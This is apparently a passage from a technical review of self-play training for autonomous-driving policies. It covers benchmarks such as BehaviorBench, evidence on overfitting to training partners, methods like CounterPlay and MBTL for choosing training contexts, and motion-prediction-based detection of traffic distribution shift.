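The case for large-scale self-play rests largely on Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in *Robust autonomy emerges from self-play* (2025). Training lasted ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*.

Gigaflow varies its drivers through reward conditioning. As in TerraZero, the reward weights vary and the policy receives them as inputs, so one network can drive cautiously or aggressively. Sisask and colleagues used the same technique and checked its effect. Cars with a collision penalty in the lowest tenth of the range were involved in 49% of collisions, although only 19% of random pairs would include such a car. Careful drivers therefore met reckless ones during training.

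In several tests, Gigaflow drove among vehicles that its copies didn't control. Sisask and colleagues list driving scores of 92 to 99 out of 100 on three CARLA benchmarks. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo recordings, Gigaflow drove in Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) traffic and collided in 0.43% of scenarios, compared with 0.61% for a car that followed the recorded human path. Its score of 93.8 on nuPlan's val14, mentioned earlier, is also from reactive traffic.

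Its best-known safety figure, more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, comes from a self-play test. It therefore gives no evidence about unfamiliar drivers.

### Eight kinds of traffic in BehaviorBench

BehaviorBench, which Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, keeps the starting scenes fixed and changes the drivers. A planner controls one car, and one of eight kinds of traffic surrounds it:

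- IDM drivers follow their lane and adjust their speed to the car ahead.
- PPO drivers use a self-play policy with a simple reward for reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road.
- SMART drivers use a network that imitates recorded human driving.
- Replayed drivers repeat their recorded paths.
- Aggressive, normal and cautious drivers use one reward-conditioned self-play policy with different weights, and an eighth kind of traffic mixes the three.

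The benchmark has two sets of 1,000 scenes from Waymo's validation recordings. Random1k is a uniform sample. Interactive1k contains the scenes with the highest interactivity scores, which depend on factors such as how many recorded paths cross the ego vehicle's, how often a collision is less than three seconds away, and how crowded the scene is. The benchmark halves a scene's score if the ego vehicle doesn't need to turn or change lanes.

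The planner's score for a scene is

[no at-fault collision]·[stayed on the road]·[goal reached]·(0.2·comfort + 0.5·lane alignment + 0.3·lane centring)

An at-fault collision is one that the ego vehicle causes, for example by driving into a car ahead. Any of the three failures reduces the score to zero. Among PPO drivers, the PPO planner reached 96.9% of its goals on Interactive1k but scored only 59.5 out of 100, because its driving was uncomfortable and often misaligned with the lane.

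The table compares the four single planners on Interactive1k, first among PPO drivers and then among IDM drivers. PDM is the rule-based PDM-Closed planner.

| Planner | Score | Relative loss | Goals reached | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 20.5 → 15.1 | 27% | 21.0% → 15.4% | 1.5% → 1.7% |
| PDM | 29.1 → 24.0 | 17% | 30.6% → 24.8% | 0.9% → 1.7% |
| SMART | 33.3 → 27.7 | 17% | 41.2% → 34.0% | 3.5% → 14.3% |
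| PPO | 59.5 → 46.7 | 22% | 96.9% → 80.2% | 0.5% → 4.0% |

### Does the PPO planner overfit to its partners?

The PPO planner lost 12.8 points when IDM drivers replaced PPO drivers, while the other planners lost only about 5 each. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training partners, but the PPO planner also started from a much higher score. If slow IDM traffic makes a sixth of the goals unreachable for every planner, one that reaches nearly all its goals loses many more points than one that reaches a fifth of them. The PPO planner's relative loss was 22%, within the other planners' range of 17% to 27%.

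Its at-fault collisions are better evidence of overfitting, since they rose eightfold, from 5 to 40 in 1,000 scenes. Random variation in which scenes were chosen is very unlikely to explain the rise. However, SMART's at-fault collisions rose fourfold, and by more in absolute terms, even though it learned from human recordings and never trained with PPO drivers. IDM traffic evidently also causes trouble for a planner that didn't learn by self-play.

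At-fault collisions also explain only part of the PPO planner's lower score. They rose by 3.5 percentage points, while the share of goals reached fell by 16.7 points. In most of the extra failures, the planner either ran out of time or had a collision that wasn't its fault.

On Random1k, the PPO planner's relative loss was 8%, compared with 1% to 6% for the other single planners, which suggests some overfitting. Its at-fault collisions also rose, from 3 to 14 in 1,000, but overfitting may not be the cause, because those of PDM, which has no training partners to overfit to, rose almost as much, from 2 to 12.

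PPO traffic may also be easier because its cars disappear sooner. BehaviorBench removes a car once it reaches its goal, and a policy with a simple goal reward tends to drive there fast. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPACER* that removing cars this way makes a scene progressively easier. Both kinds of traffic start with the same number of cars, but if the road empties faster with PPO drivers, the comparison changes traffic density as well as driver behaviour.

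A newer policy's results suggest that how the other cars drive matters more than whether the policy has trained with them. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward-conditioned policy by self-play and tested it in its normal style on Interactive1k. Among its own copies, its scores ranged from 68.5 when they drove aggressively to 49.4 when they drove cautiously, which is almost the same as the 49.0 it scored among IDM drivers. Among the benchmark's PPO drivers, which it had never trained with, it scored 66.8, higher than the 60.6 it scored among its own normal-style copies.

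Training the PPO planner longer with copies of itself didn't remove its problem with IDM traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions saved during training, up to 100 billion steps, or about 317 years of driving. When the planner drove among PPO drivers, its at-fault collisions stayed near zero throughout. Among IDM drivers, they were about ten times as frequent and didn't steadily decline. The gap between the two kinds of traffic was even larger for a version with a more detailed reward.

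A fairer test would be to train an otherwise identical planner among IDM drivers and test both planners in both kinds of traffic. If the IDM-trained planner also did worse among IDM drivers, that would suggest IDM traffic is harder. If each planner did best among the kind of drivers it trained with, the case for overfitting would be much stronger.

### Drivers who can't react

The PPO planner's score on Interactive1k fell to 38.8 and its at-fault collision rate rose to 21.2% when it drove among replayed human drivers. Replayed cars, as in MetaDrive's Waymo tests, don't react to the ego vehicle, so these results don't show how the planner would perform among human drivers who do. In the formula for p, the other drivers' actions b become a fixed sequence that depends on time and not on the state.

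The recorded traffic is only guaranteed to be safe for a car that moves as the original one did. A faster car reaches each junction earlier, when the recorded traffic may be in the way. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how far a similar self-play policy strays from the human path. The policy took much the same route as the human driver but drove much too fast. On average, its position differed by 13.3 metres along the direction of travel and by only 2.4 metres sideways.

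SMART, which imitates human driving, got its best Interactive1k score, 37.7, in replayed traffic. Replay therefore partly measures how closely a planner follows the recorded driver. A poor result suggests that the planner's timing doesn't suit human traffic, but it doesn't measure how often the planner would crash among human drivers, who react to other cars but may do so less reliably than copies of the policy.

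In cross-play, policies from separate training runs drive together, so the other cars still react to the policy being tested. Wang and colleagues used it to check their city-adapted policies for habits specific to one run, though it can miss habits that all the runs share.

### A hybrid planner

Distelzweig and colleagues' own remedy is to use the PPO policy only when a rule-based planner finds no acceptable action. The hybrid works as follows:

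1. PDM predicts that every other car will keep its present velocity for four seconds.
2. It generates 15 possible paths with different target speeds and scores them for safety, progress and comfort.
3. If at least one path scores above zero, the car follows the best.
4. If all score zero, the planner takes the PPO policy's eight most probable actions, simulates each for one second and picks the best.

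PDM can't change lanes, so it gets stuck in scenes that require negotiation. The PPO policy can get it out of these scenes, and the scoring step filters out some of the policy's worse actions.

On Interactive1k with IDM drivers, the hybrid had at-fault collisions in 0.5% of scenes, compared with 4.0% for PPO alone. But it reached only 66.7% of its goals, while PPO reached 80.2%. Its score was slightly higher, 48.5 against 46.7, because it drove more smoothly and kept better to its lane. The safety improvement is useful, but the PPO policy inside the hybrid predicts IDM drivers no better than before. In replayed traffic, where cars neither hold a constant velocity nor respond to the planner, the hybrid still had at-fault collisions in 14.6% of scenes.

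In interactive scenes, the hybrid's score gradually fell as its planning horizon grew beyond about one second. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that other cars won't respond to the ego vehicle. The planner becomes too cautious because it doesn't account for gaps that other drivers would open.

### What failed in the Tartu policies

Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce Gigaflow's general approach with networks about a tenth of the size. On the CARLA benchmarks, their driving scores were between 17 and 30, far below Gigaflow's. In Waymax with IDM drivers, their two policies collided in 2.2% and 4.3% of scenarios. Varying the drivers' rewards was therefore not enough to match Gigaflow's results.

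Some failures involve the policy relying on other drivers to cooperate. In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake when another car was coming towards it. Both cars braked, and then neither moved out of the way. In training, the oncoming car would have been another copy of the policy, which might have found a way round.

Sisask and colleagues also examined 56 failures in Waymax. In 14%, a car ahead or coming from the side braked, and the ego vehicle hit it. In another 11%, the ego vehicle entered another car's lane and that car hit it. About a third of the failures were collisions with the road edge, and in a fifth, another vehicle had appeared in front of the ego vehicle or inside it. Unfamiliar driver behaviour could explain the first two groups but is unlikely to explain the others.

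The red-light violations in CARLA have different causes. In about 84% of the 110 cases the researchers watched, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training simulator did not. In the rest, the policy drove round the stop line through the oncoming lane, which avoided the penalty. Training with more varied partners wouldn't fix this detour, because the fault is in the reward. Poor results in a new simulator can therefore look like overfitting to partners even when they mostly have other causes.

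### Adding human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tried to make self-play policies drive more like humans, using as little as 30 minutes of human driving data. They first trained a network on this data by behaviour cloning, then trained a new policy from scratch by self-play, with the same type of penalty as in NOMAD for departing from the cloned network. The rest of the reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

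In 10,000 scenes with replayed human traffic, 30 minutes of data lowered the rate of at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%. With three hours, the rate was 0.6%, and the remaining collisions were less severe. The share of collisions with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The policy also slowed down, averaging 64 time steps per drive instead of 38.

The overall success rate rose only from 96.7% without human data to 96.8% with 30 minutes of it, partly because the policy left the road in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%. At-fault collisions still occurred in 2.1% to 2.8% of 200 especially difficult scenes. The human data made the policy's timing more compatible with recorded traffic, but the other cars couldn't react, so the improvement doesn't show how the policy would handle unfamiliar drivers who do.

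The same study provides some of the best evidence that training partners matter. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies in replayed traffic. With replayed cars, these policies had at-fault collision rates of 0.2% to 0.3%, lower than those of any self-play policy, but among copies of themselves their rates were 0.8% to 1.2%. Self-play with at least 30 minutes of human data kept collisions among copies to 0.2% or less. Each group of policies therefore did better than the other with the kind of partner it had trained with. A difference in traffic difficulty can't explain this reversal, although the comparison covers replayed drivers and copies, not IDM drivers.

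Chang and colleagues use a large model of human driving instead of a small cloned network. The model takes the whole scene as input and rewards each self-play driver for actions that a person would probably take. A second term penalises differences between the policy's action probabilities and the model's. The method raised a standard realism score from 0.710 for ordinary self-play to 0.741. The average distance between the recorded path and the closest simulated path fell from 12.7 to 4.1 metres.

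More human-like traffic should be useful for testing other planners, but a realism score doesn't measure how safely a policy responds to unfamiliar drivers. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, a version of SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, yet caused more collisions in replayed traffic than a policy trained by self-play with 30 minutes of human data.

### Retrying failed drives

Wei and colleagues' method, CounterPlay, starts from their reward-conditioned policy and looks for ways to complete the drives that the policy fails. It returns the simulator to a moment before the failure and has the policy try again in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a retry only if the car reaches its goal without causing another car to crash or leave the road, or to do so earlier than it otherwise would have. The chosen retry must then succeed again with fresh random draws.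 Training teaches the policy to take the successful actions when driving in its normal style.

The extra training used 1 billion steps, 1% of the original amount. Wei and colleagues compared CounterPlay with the same amount of further self-play and with an adapted version of Cornelisse and colleagues' method that adds a human-driving penalty to the existing policy. The table gives Interactive1k scores, with the PPO planner and the hybrid for comparison.

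| Policy | PPO drivers | IDM drivers | Replayed drivers | Relative loss, PPO to IDM drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO planner | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 | 22% |
| PDM+PPO hybrid | 59.4 | 48.5 | 41.7 | 18% |
| Reward-conditioned self-play | 66.8 | 49.0 | 55.7 | 27% |
| + more self-play | 65.3 | 50.9 | 53.5 | 22% |
| + human-driving penalty | 63.0 | 44.9 | 55.7 | 29% |
| + CounterPlay | 73.5 | 59.7 | 63.5 | 19% |

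The reward-conditioned policy scored much higher in replayed traffic but barely higher among IDM drivers. Even the replay gain may not come from the variety of partners, because the conditioned policy also had a more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping.

Adding the human-driving penalty lowered the score among IDM drivers, but on Random1k it raised that score to 69.3, compared with 65.3 for more self-play. Imitating people seems to help with IDM traffic in ordinary scenes and to hurt in difficult ones, where the policy may need to be more assertive. Wei and colleagues added the penalty late in training, so their result is weaker evidence about training with human data from the start.

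CounterPlay had the best score in all eight kinds of traffic. Compared with more self-play, it gained 8.8 points among IDM drivers, 10.0 in replayed traffic and 8.3 among normal-style copies of the original policy. Wei and colleagues interpret the larger gains among unfamiliar drivers as greater robustness, but most of the improvement appears to be better driving in general, since the gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic narrows only a little.

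The failures that CounterPlay repaired support this reading. Across the eight kinds of traffic, the original policy ran out of time in 23.1% of tests and caused a collision in only 3.8%. CounterPlay turned 45.9% of the time-outs into successful drives, compared with 4.9% for additional self-play. Giving the original policy the aggressive weights raised its average score from 58.5 to 69.9 without further training, but at-fault collisions rose to 4.4%. Much of what looked like poor generalisation was hesitation. Unlike the aggressive weights, CounterPlay made the policy less hesitant while lowering at-fault collisions, to 2.6%. Additional self-play lowered them further, to 2.2%.

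### Changing the training partners

Another approach makes some training partners difficult. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) reward half of the cars for creating situations in which their neighbours' policy is uncertain because it lacks experience. The other half learn to drive safely among them. Uncertainty was a good guide to difficulty, since the most uncertain cars failed 14.8 times as often as the least uncertain ones.

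Without further training, the resulting policy reached 99.12% on nuPlan's val14, compared with 97.97% for standard self-play, and 82.39% on the Argoverse 2 dataset, compared with 78.03%. These results are encouraging evidence for zero-shot transfer, but the datasets also contain new roads and scenes, so the improvement can't all be attributed to better handling of unfamiliar drivers.

A simpler option is to put several kinds of driver into training. *DriveZero* (2026) compared two policies trained in a mixture of replayed and IDM traffic. One controlled only the ego vehicle, while the other also controlled up to ten more cars. Their average performance over six closed-loop tests was about the same, even though the self-play policy had twice as many training updates. Self-play may add little when the training traffic is already varied. However, both policies had trained with IDM and replayed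 drivers, so a test of generalisation would need a kind of driver that neither had encountered, such as SMART.

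## Choosing which traffic conditions to train on

A simulator can produce far more kinds of traffic than a developer has time to train on. The developer has to decide which to use and how many policies to train.

### One policy, many policies or a few

One option is to train a single policy for all contexts. The policy can receive the context as an input or infer it with a context encoder. But different contexts may require conflicting behaviors, so training in one can worsen performance in another, a problem known as negative transfer.

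The other extreme is to train a separate policy for each context. These policies can't interfere with one another, but 50 contexts need 50 training runs, and some may produce poor policies.

In *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Li and colleagues (2024) study a compromise in which they train a few policies, each in one context, and reuse each policy wherever it does better than the others. For example, policies trained at 15 and 40 vehicles per kilometre might together cover every density from 5 to 50. Their method, model-based transfer learning (MBTL), chooses the training contexts one at a time.

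### How MBTL chooses the next context

Training a policy is slow, but testing it in another context is quick. MBTL takes advantage of this by repeating four steps:

1. For each context not yet used, it estimates how well a policy trained there would do in that same context.
2. It estimates how much worse that policy would do in every other context.
3. It trains a policy in the context with the largest expected gain over the existing policies.
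4. It tests the new policy in all the contexts and updates the best score so far in each.

The estimate in step 1 comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model based on the assumption that similar contexts have similar scores. For each context ω, it gives an estimate μ(ω) and a standard deviation σ(ω), which grows with the distance from contexts already used. One or two scores are too few for useful estimates, so MBTL begins with a warm-up that trains three more policies in contexts where the existing ones do worst.

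For step 2, MBTL assumes that the loss is proportional to the distance between the training context ω and the test context ω'. With θ for the loss per unit of distance, the expected gain is

gain(ω) = average over ω' of max{0, μ(ω) + √β·σ(ω) − θ|ω − ω'| − B(ω')}

where B(ω') is the best score so far in ω'. The term √β·σ(ω) is a bonus for uncertain contexts, and β sets its size. No gain is below zero because the old policies remain available wherever the new one does worse.

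In an example with invented numbers, the three contexts are densities of 20, 40 and 60 vehicles per kilometre. A policy trained at 20 scores 0.9 at 20, 0.8 at 40 and 0.4 at 60. MBTL estimates that a policy trained at 40 would score 0.85 at that density and adds a bonus of 0.05. For a policy trained at 60, the estimate at that density is 0.65 and the bonus is 0.10. The slope θ is 0.01, so a difference of 20 vehicles per kilometre between training and test lowers the estimated score by 0.2.

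| Next training density | Gain at 20 | Gain at 40 | Gain at 60 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.133 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.117 |

The 0.30 in the first row is the policy's expected score at a density of 60 (0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70) minus the existing score of 0.40. MBTL therefore trains at a density of 40, which should help in two contexts.

### A threshold between two densities

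Traffic can change much more between 40 and 60 vehicles per kilometre than between 20 and 40, although the linear assumption treats the first step as no more serious than the second. In *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction*, Zhang, Macke and colleagues (2021) fitted a simple model to simulated traffic on a single-lane road. In the model, cars travel freely at 21 metres per second up to a critical density of 40 vehicles per kilometre. Above that density the flow falls, reaching zero at 140. The average speed is therefore the same at 20 and 40 vehicles per kilometre, but drops to 11 metres per second at 60.

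In the invented example, a policy trained at 40 would then have trained only in free-flowing traffic. Suppose it scores the estimated 0.85 at 40 but only 0.4 at 60, no better than the first policy. Training it then gives an average gain of 0.017. A policy trained at 60 that scored the estimated 0.65 there would have given an average gain of at least 0.083, five times as much.

MBTL would recover in this case, because it records the true score of 0.4 and trains at 60 next. The mistake wastes one training run, and could waste more with 50 contexts and several thresholds.

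Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, as Chapman and colleagues point out, a policy can generalise from a single context to unseen ones only if the contexts share some structure. Cho and colleagues checked their assumption by comparing the losses that the linear rule predicted with those they observed. The correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5 in many of their tests, above 0.6 for eco-driving and close to 0 for one simulated robot. At a correlation of 0.4, distance accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the losses.

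The rule also predicts the same loss in both directions. But when Cho and colleagues trained controllers for traffic lights, performance dropped when a controller moved from light traffic to heavy traffic. If performance drops less in the reverse move, the rule underestimates the benefit of training in heavy traffic.

### Eco-driving and driving advice

Two of the traffic tests in Cho and colleagues involve driving policies. In the eco-driving test, the policy sets the acceleration of some of the cars approaching a traffic light, and its reward balances average speed against emissions. The researchers varied one condition at a time, from a tenth of its default value to five times that value, in 50 contexts:

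- the inflow, from 40 to 2,000 vehicles per hour
- the share of cars under the policy's control, from 2% to 100%
- the green phase, from 3.5 to 175 seconds

In the advisory test, a human driver receives advice on speed or acceleration and follows it for a fixed time before the next advice arrives. This time is the context, and it takes 40 values. Increasing it changes the transition dynamics because the same advice stays in effect longer, although the surrounding drivers behave as before. The test uses a ring road with 22 cars, one of which receives advice, and a motorway where 2,000 vehicles an hour meet 300 an hour from a ramp.

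The table gives average scores over all contexts, on a scale from 0 to 1, from three runs. The shared policy receives the context as an input. The oracle is given the performance of every possible policy in every context in advance. The last column is the average number of policies that MBTL needed to match the better of the separate and shared policies.

| Condition varied | Separate policies | Shared policy | 15 random contexts | 15 MBTL contexts | Oracle | Policies needed |
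|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eco-driving, controlled share | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| Eco-driving, inflow | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| Eco-driving, green phase | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 2.3 |
| Ring, acceleration advice | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 3.3 |
| Ring, speed advice | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 3.0 |
| Ramp, acceleration advice | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 13.0 |
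| Ramp, speed advice | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 2.3 |

MBTL reduced training the most in the first two rows, where it trained about a thirtieth as many policies as there were contexts. For acceleration advice on the ramp, the three runs needed 3, 4 and 32 policies. Cho and colleagues prove that the average shortfall of MBTL's choices tends to zero as it trains more policies, but they assume that training in a given context always has the same result. The ramp runs suggest that chance differences in training can greatly change how many policies MBTL needs.

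Luck also helps to explain why the separate policies did so badly. Reusing policies from other contexts raised the first eco-driving score from 0.53 to 0.65, which would have been unlikely if each policy had learned to drive well in its own context. Reuse helps partly because a good policy can replace one from a neighbouring context whose training failed.

Having several policies mattered more than how their contexts were chosen. Training on fifteen random contexts beat both the separate and the shared policies in every row. Compared with random choice, MBTL scored 0.02 to 0.03 higher in four rows, almost the same on the ring and lower in one ramp test. Over ten traffic tests, including three with traffic lights, random choice averaged 0.759 and MBTL 0.767. A simpler method that used the linear rule but assumed equal training scores everywhere averaged 0.747. Fifteen contexts out of 40 or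 50 leave few large gaps however they are chosen, so the choice should matter more to a developer who can train on only three.

The scores for sets of policies are also based on using whichever policy tested best in each context. A car on the road would first have to recognise the context, which the car in the counting example sometimes got wrong.

In two of the three eco-driving runs with varying inflow, a single policy was enough to match the baselines. Training in one well-chosen context thus gave better results across all 50 contexts than training one shared policy in all of them.

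### Which single condition transfers best

Zhang and colleagues searched for such a condition directly. Their automated vehicles are meant to reduce congestion for everyone on a main road with a merging ramp. Cars on the main road have to slow down for merging ones, which can set off stop-and-go waves. The automated vehicles all use the same policy, and each observes its own speed, the cars directly ahead and behind, and the next car due to merge.

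The researchers trained 30 policies, one for each combination of the training conditions below. Each took about seven hours.

| Condition | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Main-road inflow (vehicles per hour) | 1,650, 1,850 or 2,000 | 1,600 to 2,000 |
| Ramp inflow (vehicles per hour) | 200 | 200 |
| Share of automated vehicles | 10%, 30%, 50%, 80% or 100% | up to 40% |
| Position of automated vehicles | random or evenly spaced | random or evenly spaced |
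| Road | one lane, one ramp | the same, then two ramps or two lanes |

Zhang and colleagues show that a policy trained at 1,650 vehicles per hour, with 30% automated vehicles evenly spaced, let fewer vehicles through and produced lower speeds as the inflow rose. The policy that transferred best was trained at 2,000 vehicles per hour, with 30% automated vehicles in random positions. On the single-lane road, it improved on purely human traffic even when only 1% of the vehicles were automated.

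Random positions in training gave better results even when the test vehicles were evenly spaced. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random positions produce more varied situations, and that high inflow does the same because stop-and-go traffic contains both crowded and empty stretches. A share of 30% lets a vehicle practise both close to other automated vehicles and far from them. (The human drivers' parameters didn't vary, unlike in the experiments with randomised drivers.)

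The linear rule in MBTL would probably not have picked 2,000 vehicles per hour first, even though this inflow, the top of the range, was the best one to train on. If every policy did equally well at the inflow it was trained on, the rule would rank 1,850 above 2,000, because 1,850 is on average 106 vehicles per hour away from the test inflows and 2,000 is 200 away. MBTL tests each policy after training it, so it could still have found that 2,000 was better, but only after training a policy there.

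Zhang and colleagues chose the best policy by its results in the single-lane test conditions, so those results may overstate its performance. They tested it on other roads after choosing it, which makes those results more convincing. On roads with two ramps, the policy's advantage over human traffic shrank as the ramps got closer together, though some remained at 200 metres. When the ramps are close, a queue at the second affects traffic at the first, but an automated vehicle approaching the first ramp can't observe that queue.

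With two lanes, the automated vehicles drove only in the right-hand lane, next to the ramp, where they made up 10% to 40% of the traffic. About 4% more vehicles got through than in human-driven traffic, and the average speed roughly doubled. It was still unknown whether a policy could also reduce congestion by controlling vehicles in the left-hand lane.

One policy may have been enough here because the conditions were so similar. The highest test inflow was 1.25 times the lowest. In the eco-driving test it was 50 times the lowest, and 15 policies still did better than one or two.

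### Real intersections and several conditions at once

*IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024) extended eco-driving to models of 16,334 real intersections in ten American cities. Varying the traffic flow, vehicle types and weather gives about a million scenarios. Policies trained with PPO and DDPG often did worse than human driving even at the intersections where they had trained (see the section on road layouts). Two algorithms designed for cooperation between vehicles did no better.

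Jayawardana and colleagues then gave PPO and DDPG two harder tests. In one, every value of each condition appeared in training, but some combinations appeared only in testing. Human driving, simulated with a calibrated Intelligent Driver Model, did better than the trained policies in almost all cases. In the other, policies trained in Salt Lake City also performed poorly in Atlanta. Under the scoring rules, a policy gets no credit for lower emissions if fewer vehicles pass through the intersection.

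These results confirm that a single shared policy can fail badly, but the study doesn't compare it with separate policies or a small set of policies. Vindula Jayawardana and Cathy Wu worked on both IntersectionZoo and MBTL, so the evidence isn't fully independent.

The benchmark also shows that MBTL is far from being able to choose training conditions for realistic traffic. Cho and colleagues designed MBTL for one varying condition, but intersections differ in lane length, speed limit, gradient and many other ways. Ten values for each of six conditions would give a million contexts, and testing every new policy in all of them would no longer be quick.

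Later work relaxes some of MBTL's assumptions. A 2026 extension, SD-MBTL, detects how policies generalise across contexts and then switches to a suitable way of choosing which contexts to train on, according to *Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Outside driving, *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) uses a statistical model of how tasks depend on one another to decide which ones to learn from.

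*Task Specialization Fine-Tuning* itself changes the role of the shared policy. Its method, TSFT, trains one policy across all the contexts, makes several copies and gives each copy further training in a different region. It divides a fixed training budget among the copies by predicting how each copy's score in a context will change with further training y:

score(y) = L ± B·e^(−dy)

Here L is the level at which the score settles, B is the size of the remaining change and d is its speed. The sign is minus when the score rises and plus when it falls, which can happen because training a copy in one region can make it worse in others. After each round of training, TSFT updates its predictions and divides up the next part of the budget.

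TSFT measures success by coverage, the share of contexts in which at least one copy reaches a set standard. Coverage would suit driving better than an average score, which can hide a few dangerous contexts. None of the experiments involved driving, but one varied the gravity and friction for a simulated four-legged robot. The shared policy covered 31% of the contexts, and further training across all of them left that figure unchanged. With the same additional budget, three specialised copies covered 98%. The benefit was much smaller for planning delivery routes with time windows, where three copies covered 45.8% of the contexts, compared with 44.8% after further shared training.

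## Detecting changed traffic with motion-prediction models

A car may meet traffic that none of its policies were trained on, even if the developer chose the training conditions carefully. The counting car described earlier couldn't detect that drivers had begun to cut in more abruptly. A motion-prediction model, which forecasts the paths of nearby vehicles, can reveal such a change. If the model was trained on gentle cut-ins, its forecast errors will be larger than usual when drivers cut in abruptly.

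### Why prediction errors rise

In the earlier notation, a motion-prediction model estimates p(o'|o,e,m,ψ), the part of the transition dynamics that concerns the other vehicles. Its inputs are usually their recent paths and a map. It doesn't receive the drivers' habits ψ, so it learns an average over the drivers in its training data. Its error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions, averaged over the forecast or measured at its end. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) used prediction errors to detect changed dynamics in common reinforcement learning environments.

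The model's average error can rise either because the car spends more time in situations that are hard to predict or because drivers become less predictable. The overall average is Σ P(s)·err(s), where P(s) is the share of time the car spends in situation s and err(s) is the model's average error there. Suppose the error is 0.5 metres on open road and 2 metres at busy junctions, and the car spends 10% of its time at junctions. The average is then 0.65 metres. On a city route with 50% junctions, it rises to 1.25 metres, although every driver behaves as before. The average would also reach 1.25 metres if the car kept to its old route but drivers became so much less predictable that the error in each situation nearly doubled.

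Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, call a change in the mix of situations covariate shift. In concept shift, the same observed traffic develops differently than it did in training. Only concept shift is a dynamics shift as defined here. A detector that monitors average error responds to both, so it can give unnecessary warnings at junctions even when the policy has had plenty of practice with them. Conversely, according to *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025), a method designed to detect changed transitions can fail to identify unfamiliar states.

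One way to separate the causes is to compare each error with errors from similar situations. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that errors in ordinary traffic fall into a low group and a high group. The high group made up between 6% and 42% of errors, depending on the model and the recordings. Their detector decides which group an error belongs to and compares it with that group's normal range. However, it has to choose the group from the error alone, because the number of nearby vehicles and their speeds hardly changed when the errors moved from one group to the other. It could therefore mistake a large error caused by an unfamiliar kind of driver for a normal error in the high group.

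Some shifts appear only after particular actions. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) includes a test in which the dynamics change only when the agent takes one specific action. The signal is intermittent for a detector that ignores the action but consistent for one that takes it into account. In traffic, drivers who no longer make room for a merging car may look normal until the ego vehicle tries to merge.

### Three held-out tests in ControlledShifts

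Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, measured how much prediction models degrade on unusual scenes. They took about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings and divided them in several ways, each time using 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. A random division served as the control. The other three divisions reserve a particular kind of scene for the test:

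- The background-agent test uses labels from people who judged which road users affected the ego vehicle. It holds out the scenes with the most road users who did not, and removes those road users before the model makes its prediction. The forecast for the ego vehicle should ideally stay the same.
- The ego-safety test gives each scene a score for how much the surrounding traffic endangers the ego vehicle, and holds out the highest-scoring scenes.
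- The environment test converts each map into a graph, summarises the graph's structure as a list of numbers and sorts the lists into ten clusters. It holds out the clusters that are most clearly separate from the rest.

The study compares four transformer models, ranging from AutoBot (1.5 million parameters) to MTR (27.2 million). A fifth, naive model receives only the ego vehicle's past path, with no map and no other traffic. Each model forecasts six possible paths. The table shows how much the final-position error of the closest path increased from the validation scenes to the test scenes.

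| Model | Random division | Background agents | Ego safety | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1% | 12% | 3% | −5% |
| AutoBot | −1% | 27% | 21% | 37% |
| SceneTransformer | 1% | 23% | 8% | 17% |
| Wayformer | 1% | 21% | 11% | 8% |
| MTR | 0% | 21% | 11% | 8% |

All the scenes come from the same set of recordings, so the tests don't introduce a new population of drivers. They change only the mix of scenes and, in one case, the model's input. Errors still rose by 8% to 37% for the four main models, so a similar rise in a real car wouldn't show that other drivers had changed their habits.

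The naive model never receives other road users as input, so removing them can't affect it. Yet its error rose by 12% in the background-agent test. The held-out scenes must be harder to predict for some other reason, which probably accounts for part of the other models' increases in error too. In the environment test, the naive model did slightly better on the held-out roads, while all the others did worse. This suggests that the unfamiliar road structure caused the others' errors to rise, even though the held-out roads were mostly long, straight and simpler than those in training.

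The background-agent test is also not a test of denser traffic. It selects crowded scenes but then removes much of the crowd. (An appendix describes the test scenes as densely populated, which fits the original scenes better than the altered ones.)

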